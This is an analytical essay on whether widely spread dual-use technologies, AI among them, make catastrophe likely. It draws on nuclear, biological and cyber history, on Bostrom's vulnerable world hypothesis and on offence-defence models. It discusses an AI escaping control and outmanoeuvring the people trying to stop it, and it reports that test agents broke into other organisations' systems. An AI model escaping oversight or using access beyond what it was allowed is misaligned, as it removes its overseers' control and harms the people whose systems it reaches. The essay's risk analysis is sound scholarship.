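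A fierce dispute over publication began in 2011, after two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in research. In December an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Opponents thought the papers would help somebody start a pandemic. The board withdrew its objection in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared by June.

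The United States then paused funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017. Restricting information remained difficult, because researchers could take a paper that one journal rejected to another. In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, after two leading journals rejected the paper. The project cost about $100,000.

DNA suppliers are easier to monitor than people who read journals. In 2009 several large companies formed a consortium whose members screen both the sequences ordered and the customers. The members say they account for about 80 per cent of the market, but most countries do not legally require such screening. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that should have alarmed suppliers, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. Bostrom suggests limiting DNA synthesis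 to a few closely monitored providers, so that people could not buy their own machines. Manufacturers have since begun selling such machines.

Nobody is known to have killed anyone with a virus made from ordered DNA. The papers have been public for years, so either very few people want to do this or the other requirements are hard to meet, and probably both. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to carry out biological attacks and had the money, but lacked the skill.

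The record is less reassuring when accidents are included. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned almost unchanged, which is hard to explain unless it had been stored frozen. Many virologists suspect a vaccine trial or a laboratory escape, and by one estimate about 700,000 people died. American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, professional scientists, rather than people misusing their publications, have already caused the kind of catastrophe that screening is meant to prevent.

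### The cases side by side

| | Insight | What else people needed | Time until many had it | Worst harm so far | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fission can sustain an explosive chain reaction | Fissile material, large plants, skilled staff | Nine states after eight decades, no known non-state group | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, by the first holder | Scarce material, treaties, alliances |
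| Dynamite | A way to make a powerful explosive safe to handle | Very little for a buyer | Factories in 14 countries within ten years | Hundreds of deaths in political bombings | Small reach of each bomb, regulation, policing |
| Consumer drones | None in particular | Explosives, and for mass use an army's organisation | About six years to armed groups, about twelve to mass warfare | Thousands of casualties in Ukraine, by states | Small loads, short range, jamming |
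| Stolen hacking tools | A flaw in Windows | A program to exploit it, which the leak supplied | At once | More than $10 billion in damage, by a state | Patches |
| Laboratory-made viruses | Published sequences and methods | DNA, a laboratory, practical skill | Many professional laboratories within about two decades | No known attack, but possibly the 1977 pandemic, by accident | Skill, screening, few people with the motive |

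The capability spread fastest where people could buy or copy the finished product, and slowest where each new holder had to obtain a scarce material or learn a difficult craft. Secrecy about the basic idea explains little of the difference between the rows, since people soon knew the ideas behind both the atomic bomb and dynamite.

The technologies that spread to almost anyone could do only limited harm with each use, while those that could kill hundreds of thousands of people at once stayed with states or professional laboratories. Nothing in the table is both as cheap as a drone and as destructive as a nuclear weapon. This may be because great destructive power tends to require great resources. Bostrom instead attributes it to luck, because physics happened to make the bomb hard to build and he sees no reason why the next discovery has to be as difficult. Five cases are too few to show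 which explanation is right.

The table also offers little support for a common version of premise 4, in which the danger comes mainly from the least responsible member of a large crowd. Only the bombers who used dynamite fit it. States caused the worst harm with nuclear weapons, drones and stolen software, and if the 1977 pandemic began with human error, the people responsible worked in medicine or research. But this pattern may hold only while the crowd can't yet do anything very destructive.

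### Feared technologies that people forget

The choice of cases makes diffusion look more harmful than a fair sample would. Historians write about dynamite because people used it to attack kings, while hardly anyone writes about feared technologies that did no harm.

Several dual-use technologies have so far done less harm than people feared. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms. The following year, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this work at Harvard for several months. Thousands of laboratories now move genes routinely, and this has caused no known epidemic. After the attacks of September 2001, officials warned repeatedly about "dirty bombs", ordinary explosives that scatter radioactive material. No terrorist has killed anyone with one. In 2013 an American activist published plans for a plastic gun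 that could be printed at home, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before the government made him take them down. Printed guns have since turned up in crimes, but they remain a small part of gun violence. OpenAI feared that people would mass-produce fake news with GPT-2. That model also did less harm than feared, though this may not be true of later models.

Like the five in the table, these examples are not a random sample. A better test would collect warnings published before a technology spread and record what happened in every case. The results would still need careful interpretation, because some of the feared harms may have been avoided only because people took the warnings seriously, as with Kennedy's warning about 25 nuclear states.

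Another bias works in the opposite direction. If a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Every surviving society therefore has a record without such a disaster, however large the risk was, so the absence of one is little evidence that the risk was low. A disaster that left plenty of survivors, such as a terrorist's nuclear bomb in one city, would have been recorded, so the absence of such disasters is real evidence.

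### Which case AI resembles

A *reference class* is the group of past cases that someone uses to judge a new one. Writers on AI often choose one early and draw most of their conclusions from it. For example, they would conclude that a few governments can control AI for decades if they compared it to the atomic bomb, but not if they compared it to dynamite.

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin says that today's potentially lethal digital technologies have more in common with dynamite than with nuclear weapons. In her 2020 article, she contrasts the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, with machine learning, where private companies lead the research. The dynamite comparison works well for the use of AI, because people can use AI without understanding it and adapt it to purposes its makers never imagined, and the companies that sell it want as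 many customers as possible.

Dynamite is a poor comparison for building AI. Nobel could work on it in a shed, while a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Cronin describes the products of a closed revolution as expensive, rare and difficult to build, and frontier models fit that description. AI is therefore open to most people as users but not as builders. Among Cronin's examples, the Kalashnikov is a better match. The Soviet Union developed the rifle, kept it for a while and then distributed it for money and influence, as some developers now do with open-weight models. Recipients did not have to repeat the development, and the Soviet Union could not take the rifle back.

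For builders, the closest comparison is between fissile material and advanced chips. Both come from a few very expensive plants. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The largest data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. If chips could be controlled as tightly as plutonium, premise 3 would fail for the most capable systems.

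But AI chips differ from fissile material in ways that make AI easier to spread. Companies sell millions of chips for ordinary business, whereas few people have any legitimate use for plutonium. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, but a copied model needs chips only to run. Needing chips is a serious barrier only for someone who wants to run many copies at once.

The compute needed for a given capability is also shrinking, whereas physics sets a minimum for the material in a bomb. If the cost of an atomic bomb had fallen as fast as the cost of a fixed AI capability, anyone could have repeated the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, for roughly $1,000 by 1955. This calculation uses the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress from the previous section and the usual fall in chip prices. Controlling chips can therefore delay the spread of a particular capability for a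 few years, but it has a more lasting effect on who reaches the frontier first.

Once someone releases or steals a model's weights, the better comparison is with stolen hacking tools, which people could copy just as freely. Here too AI may be harder to contain, because a patch closes one flaw, while a model that is good at finding flaws can keep looking for others. Defenders can use the same model, but a fix only helps if people install it, as the computers left unpatched in 2017 show.

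The right comparison also depends on the harm. Dynamite and stolen software are reasonable comparisons for fraud and break-ins, which belong to the weak version of the argument. They suggest that attacks will be frequent, that each will do limited damage, and that states will be among the most dangerous users. The history of pathogen research is more relevant to AI help with biological weapons, because a model can supply information but not DNA or a laboratory.

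The strong version of the argument, in which an AI escapes control, has no good precedent. Dynamite cannot plan, and a drone needs a pilot or a program to fly. The nearest examples are things that spread by themselves after release, such as the NotPetya malware and the 1977 influenza virus. Both spread much further than their makers could have wanted, and the virus needed only one release to do so. But neither could plan ways to defeat the people trying to stop it, which an AI that had escaped control might do.

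## Whether many holders make catastrophe likely

So far no technology has been both as cheap as a drone and as destructive as a nuclear weapon. Premise 4 holds that if one were, many people would have the power to cause a catastrophe, and somebody would cause one, deliberately or by mistake.

### Easy nukes

In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In this scenario, Szilard realises this in the 1930s and convinces the American government of the danger.

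In Bostrom's thought experiment, a nuclear bomb can be made from materials as common as glass and batteries. The government could ban nuclear physics and close the university departments, but some of the physicists who lost their jobs would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but bits of glass would remain in the landscape, and some people would have hidden their batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious would destroy many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, people give up glass and electricity and live with informers, police raids and constant monitoring. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can assemble a bomb from the ruins.

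Nielsen argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that it wasn't obvious in advance that nuclear bombs had to be so hard to make. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Bombs are expensive because of the fissile material, and physicists might have found a way to do without it.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with deserts of magnesium grains and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to start a hot enough fire could set the deserts alight, and no earlier accident would have warned the inhabitants of the danger.

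Invented cases like these show that such a technology is possible, but not that it is likely. Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and international cooperation stay as weak as they are. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes the alternative seriously. Bostrom considers the question open, though he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that the world is safe.

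### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
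- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

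Premise 4 is closest to his *Type-1 vulnerability*. The world has this vulnerability if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual "make civilizational devastation extremely likely". A technology that does more damage in a single incident can be harder to use and still make the world vulnerable.

If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, so the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same five people could release a disease that kills billions, because only one team would have to succeed. If one person could make a hydrogen bomb in an afternoon, no single bomb would end civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city.

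The weak version of the argument, in which people misuse AI as a tool, resembles the easy bombs. Each fraud or break-in does limited damage, so misuse would have to become extremely common to devastate civilisation. The strong version, in which one escaped system is enough to do so, resembles the disease. The world would still be vulnerable even if such a system remained quite difficult to build.

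### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that each of n holders has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the formula for several teams looking for the same idea, with a disaster in place of a discovery. The table gives the result for three values of p.

| Holders | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10 million |
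|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |

The chance of a catastrophe depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. When the product is small, the chance is roughly equal to it, and when the product is 1, the chance is about 63 per cent. An error of a factor of a hundred in p therefore matters as much as the same error in the number of holders. People can at least try to count holders, but nobody has measured p for a catastrophe that has never happened. Premise 4 looks obvious given the figures in the first column and far-fetched given those in the last.

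The formula also uses the same p for every holder. The first ten holders of a dangerous AI capability would probably be large companies and states, while the ten-thousandth might be a hobbyist, who may be more careless but has fewer chips and less help.

The middle column can also be interpreted another way. If only one holder in 100,000 is both willing and able to cause a catastrophe, a group of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. If willingness is a permanent trait and the group never changes, the risk is still about 10 per cent after fifty years, because a group without such a person stays harmless. If instead each holder has an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk reaches about 63 per cent within ten years.

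Real groups are somewhere in between. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, compares the apocalyptic residual to the richest 1 per cent, whose members change from year to year. This gives him hope, because he believes totalitarianism radicalises many of the people who join the residual, and reducing totalitarianism might mean that fewer join. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example is little evidence of how often this happens. Turnover also means that a group of holders with no destroyer this year may include one next year.

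Even if Ćirković's remedy worked, the benefit might be small. Nobody knows how many people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that 10,000 people belong to the residual. Halving the residual would then reduce the risk by only about 7.5 per cent, because 5,000 people would still be enough in most cases. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to give a reduction of 5 to 10 per cent.

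### When holders act alike

Holders don't act independently. They read the same news and imitate one another, and if they all run copies of the same open-weight model, those copies have the same flaws. This can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how many incidents it takes to cause one.

Imitation among holders can make catastrophe more likely even if the average number of attacks stays the same. In a hypothetical case, each attack destroys one city, and a civilisation collapses if it loses a hundred cities in a year. If 10,000 holders act independently, each with a one in 1,000 chance of attacking in a given year, they destroy about ten cities a year, and there is practically no chance of losing a hundred. If instead nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a wave of imitation raises each holder's chance to one in 100, the average is still ten a year. The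 chance of any attack in a given year falls from near certainty to 10 per cent, but the chance of losing at least a hundred cities rises from almost nothing to about 5 per cent. Bostrom expects some imitation of this kind, because after the first attack everyone would know that such an attack was an option.

In the strong version of the argument about AI, the first incident is already a global catastrophe, so the risk depends on the chance of at least one incident, which clustering lowers. The number of holders also matters less if all the available ways of building a powerful AI share a flaw that leads to loss of control. One of the first few builders will then cause the disaster, whether or not thousands more could have followed. The number of holders matters most when some methods are safe and each builder has to choose and apply one correctly.

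### Wanting to and being able to

Unless a catastrophe happens by accident, a holder has to want one and be able to cause it. Suppose that, of the people with access to a model, one in 1,000 would like to use it for mass killing and one in 100 has the skill, money and patience to succeed. If the two traits are unrelated, one user in 100,000 has both.

Skill and the intent to cause harm may well be related. Someone who has spent ten years mastering a difficult science usually has a career and a family to lose, so multiplying the share of people with the skill by the share with the intent would overestimate how many have both. But a hostile group can recruit skilled people, as Aum Shinrikyo did, though they may not have the particular skill it needs.

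AI could change p as well as n. If a model supplied all the missing skill, the share of users both willing and able to cause a catastrophe would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The chance of finding at least one such person among the same 10,000 users would then rise from 10 per cent to near certainty. If the model only helped people draft better plans for attacks they still could not carry out, that chance would stay close to 10 per cent. Download counts are therefore weak evidence about premise 4 unless we also know how much users could do without the model.

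Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to destroy civilization whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He calls this group the "apocalyptic residual" and offers no data for his estimate. At exactly one in a million, a random group of 10,000 people would have a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of a million would have a 63 per cent chance. On this estimate, deliberate destruction becomes likely only when a technology is available to roughly the general public. It is plausible that open-weight models will spread that widely, but not that the ability to train frontier models will.

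### When everyone means well

A catastrophe doesn't require malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them could take some step alone, and each decides separately whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most of them may see this, but it will still happen if one person misjudges it and acts.

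In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting and as a touch of home. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, four governments apparently knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

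Let v be the true value of the step, which is negative if it does harm. Each person estimates v with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each person wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−v), and the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − F(−v)ⁿ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and v is −1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. The chance that somebody takes it is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether anyone takes the step.

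The curse is weaker for obviously terrible ideas. With v at −4 and the same errors, only one person in about 32,000 would go ahead, and even a group of 10,000 people would have only a 27 per cent chance of including someone who did. The curse can produce a catastrophe only if there are a great many decision-makers or their errors are very large. In AI the errors may well be large, since informed people disagree about whether a very powerful system would cure most diseases or kill everyone.

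Releasing a model's weights fits the pattern closely, since one willing developer is enough. A release is also irreversible, and Bostrom and colleagues note that irreversibility makes the problem worse.

They suggest that potential actors share their information, hold a vote and respect the result, or follow existing laws. People who can't communicate can still require a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. In an example where the errors are as large as the typical differences in value between projects, each of two people should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse doesn't apply to all agents as such. But correcting for the curse protects the world only if the actors know that they are in such a situation and roughly how many others are, and the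 person who causes the harm has probably considered neither.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a rule against acting alone, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. They concede slightly less, writing that it is far from clear that such a rule would have done good overall, because dissidents and visionaries started much of what people now regard as progress. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access would presumably have voted against releasing them. Their main reply is that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse partly corrected this. People may also remember rebels who were right more readily than those who were wrong.

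The objection works well for ideas and leaks, where society can usually recover from a mistake. It gives much less support to acting alone when one mistake could do permanent damage, because no number of past successes would make up for it.

### Builders who lose control

In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, called Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about six megatons. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, poisoning islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the test to introduce *Type-0 vulnerabilities*, in which a technology has a hidden danger, so that people devastate civilisation by accident even though they have coordinated well and expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

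The corresponding accident in AI is a confident builder losing control of a system, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warns about. For such accidents, p could be far higher than for deliberate destruction. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 seems much too high for malice among ordinary users, but not obviously too high for mistakes among people building a kind of machine that nobody has built before.

In his chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky divides strategies against global risks by how many people must cooperate. A *local* strategy needs one group with enough talent, determination and money. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses. He ordinarily prefers local strategies because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier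 than changing world politics. He accepts that majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed over decades, but considers unanimous ones impossible.

Yudkowsky argues that whether a majoritarian strategy can work against dangerous AI depends on what a single AI can do. If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and well-behaved systems can protect people from the rest, it is enough for most builders to behave well. Laws could require builders to publish their safety methods and punish those whose systems cause damage. But if one defector can cause a global catastrophe, good conduct by the majority is not enough. He regards which of these cases is true as a fact about AI that people can no more choose than the speed of light.

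In the worst case, one AI could destroy humanity despite everyone else's defences, and no friendly AI could stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs appears. If each new builder has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal system, there is an even chance that at least one of the first 69 will do so. Greater care would delay the disaster but would not prevent it unless the chance fell to zero or people stopped building.

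Premise 4 is strongest in this case, but Yudkowsky considered that case unlikely. He expected sharp jumps in intelligence, so that the first AI to cross some threshold would largely determine the future. Someone would then have to get friendly AI right only once, but on the first try and before anyone built AI to a lower standard. Later builders would hardly matter, because the first system would already have saved the world or ended it. If he was right, the spread of AI would still be dangerous, but mainly because more groups could get there first and the most careful one would have less time.

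### Whether small groups can do more harm than before

Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he considers the claim that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He wrote that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them.

Hanson's post also quotes two people who had looked for a trend in how much damage small actors can do. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who helped develop the idea of the unilateralist's curse, plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that it had risen extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as Kalashnikov rifles, and the heavier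 weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend for small actors.

Kelly's claim is more plausible for killing than for other harm. An arsonist in an ancient city could kill a great many people but could not lock files in 150 countries. A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay for the weapons they steal. This objection is even stronger for AI, because thieves can copy a model. Lethality per dollar of development is therefore a poor guide to what small groups could do with AI.

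The missing trend is still evidence against a version of the law of mad science in which destruction has been getting steadily easier for everyone. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one exceptional technology and no trend. For example, the inhabitants of Nielsen's magnesium planet would also have found no trend.

Hanson also thinks that designing rules around extreme but unlikely cases goes badly, because other extreme cases call for the opposite rules. For example, strong global government might prevent an easy-nukes disaster, but it might also become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Bostrom says almost nothing about such drawbacks because he considers them well known. Hanson's complaint is fair, but it concerns how to respond to the risk and leaves open whether many holders would make a catastrophe likely.

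### Why mass killings are rare

Millions of people could kill dozens of strangers with a lorry or a fire, but hardly any do. This suggests that p, the chance that any one holder causes a catastrophe, may be tiny.

Airline pilots give a rough idea of how often people who are able to kill many others deliberately do so. A few hundred thousand people fly airliners, and most of them could kill a hundred or more passengers. Since 1994 investigators have attributed about five crashes to a pilot's deliberate act, although others dispute some of these findings. That is somewhat less than one per million pilots per year. At a rate of one per million per year, 10,000 holders would cause about one deliberate disaster a century, and a million holders would cause about one a year.

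Airlines screen pilots, and a second pilot can sometimes intervene, so the rate among unscreened people could be higher. But the pilots who crashed on purpose seem mostly to have wanted to die, and even fewer people want to destroy civilisation. Pilots' mistakes also caused many more crashes than deliberate acts did in the same period, which is another reason to expect accidents to be the larger part of the danger.

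Some people are not reassured by the rarity of attacks, because the most ambitious groups have lacked the means. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. But most terrorists want publicity, territory or a change of policy, and killing millions would not help them get it. The record therefore suggests that some people would use a weapon capable of ending civilisation, but very few. Whether that makes a catastrophe likely depends on whether thousands or millions of people have such a weapon.

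### The first holders

The last objection is that the first companies and states to reach a capability are a greater danger than the many that get it later. They have the most compute, the strongest models and the least experience with them, and nobody has yet had time to prepare defences. Historically, states have also usually done the worst damage with dual-use technologies.

If five leading laboratories each had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, the total annual risk would be about 10 per cent. A hundred later holders, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year, would pose about the same total risk. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few leaders could be as dangerous as a much larger group of later holders.

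Leaders can also have strong incentives to take risks, which Bostrom calls a *Type-2a vulnerability*. During the Second World War, American physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. They might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, even though none of them would have belonged to the apocalyptic residual.

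The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks war as the biggest threat from AI misuse, because war is severe and new technologies have often become destructive through it. States wage most wars and would be among the early holders of any important military capability. Leading laboratories have also had accidents. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but both companies had large safety teams.

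Supporters of premise 4 can reply that such incidents are a reason to worry more about followers. If companies with so much money and expertise can't keep their agents contained, a poorer and less careful builder is unlikely to do better with an equally capable system. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that no catastrophe happens while only the leaders have that system.

The two dangers also reinforce each other. A company whose rivals are six months behind can delay a release by at most six months before it loses its lead. If its rivals are only two months behind, it is more tempted to skip safety tests. The spread of AI can therefore make the leading companies more likely to cause a disaster long before a single reckless individual is able to cause one.

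## Whether defence keeps pace with the spread

When a leading company is months ahead of its rivals, everyone else also has those months to prepare. A hospital can update its computers before criminals get a model that could break into them. Premise 5 is that such preparations will not be enough.

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure it in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* by comparing what each side has to spend. They stress that each kind of attack has its own balance. AI could therefore help defend computer networks while also helping people who want to spread a disease.

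Some people are optimistic because the balance between offence and defence seems to have changed little in the past. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok pointed to a chart of deaths in conflict, which shows no long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* reasonably objects that such deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, greatly favour the attacker but have killed nobody in war since 1945, largely because states fear retaliation, which would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

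### When knowledge helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe describe when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Publication gives attackers little if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. It gives defenders a lot if they learn something new from it, a good remedy exists, and the remedy can quickly reach everyone who needs it. The last condition is easier to meet when few people have to act.

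Software flaws usually score well on all of these. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. If the flaw is in a website, only the site's owner has to act.

Locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He knew of no simple, complete remedy except to give up master keys, so owners worldwide would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing. Knowing how to enrich uranium is of almost no use to defenders, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

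### Why the habits of software security may not suit AI

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the students who copied GPT-2 objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, but OpenAI waited several months.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that both sides were borrowing from computer security, where openness works unusually well. Many misuses of AI exploit the way people live rather than flaws in software. In one early case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People have good reasons to recognise one another by voice, and a software patch can't change that.

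Detecting AI-generated material is only a partial remedy. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote and detected fake news. When they removed the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many such articles. Detecting fake voices could require companies to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms.

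Defenders have some advantages, since large technology companies employ many AI researchers, who are more likely than most criminals to discover a new method first. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open research, which might still justify publication.

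Their warning applies less to AI models that find flaws in software, because programmers can still patch those flaws. This makes cyber security a relatively easy case for defenders. If they can't keep up there, they will probably do worse where no patch exists.

### What happens when both sides search harder

A wall along half of a border gives little protection, because an invader can walk around it. Building the second half costs as much as the first but adds far more protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe think something similar happens when attackers and defenders both search for software flaws.

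Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D)/N.

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers can expect to have nine that defenders missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. The low rediscovery rates in the RAND study suggest that human searchers were still at the stage where more effort helps attackers.

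The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides search independently. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because they can repair what attackers have found.

A more important assumption is that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repair only a share r, attackers have A × (1 − rD/N) usable flaws. With r at 20 per cent, the attackers' usable flaws rise from nine, 25 and nine to about 10, 45 and 74. If r is below one half, attackers keep gaining as both sides search harder, until both have found every flaw. Better tools for finding flaws may therefore favour attackers while repairs are slow.

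### The lag as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in frontier AI and when it becomes widely available. She argues that people know during this time what attackers will soon be able to do, and can train the operators of power grids, build the newest AI into defensive software and plan how to recover from a major attack.

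The buffer may be longer or shorter than the lag between models. Good forecasts lengthen it, since defenders can start before anyone has the capability. But a newly discovered technique could suddenly make models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner also accepts that the necessary changes may be too hard to make in time.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort possible preparations by where they interrupt the path from an AI capability to harm. They give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets.

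- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that the thief doesn't know which to trust.

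Remedies for an attack on a power grid include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops half of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, an eighth of the original harm remains.

The value of a longer lead depends on how fast organisations repair vulnerable systems. Suppose defenders learn of a set of flaws on the first day, and organisations then repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After t months, a share of 0.5^(t/2) is still exposed. A four-month lead, at the low end of AISI's estimate for open-weight models, would leave 25 per cent of the originally vulnerable systems exposed, and a seven-month lead would leave about 9 per cent.

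These figures are too optimistic for several reasons. Defenders don't find every flaw on the first day. If they find flaws at a steady rate throughout the lead, the average flaw is still open on 54 per cent of systems after a four-month lead and 38 per cent after a seven-month lead. Some owners never repair anything. If one system in ten is never repaired, the original 25 and 9 per cent become about 33 and 18 per cent. Defenders also get no head start on flaws found after the lead ends.

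A small share can still be a large number of servers. Nine per cent of two million is 180,000, and an attacker can search the internet for those specifically.

### Mythos Preview and the repair backlog

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

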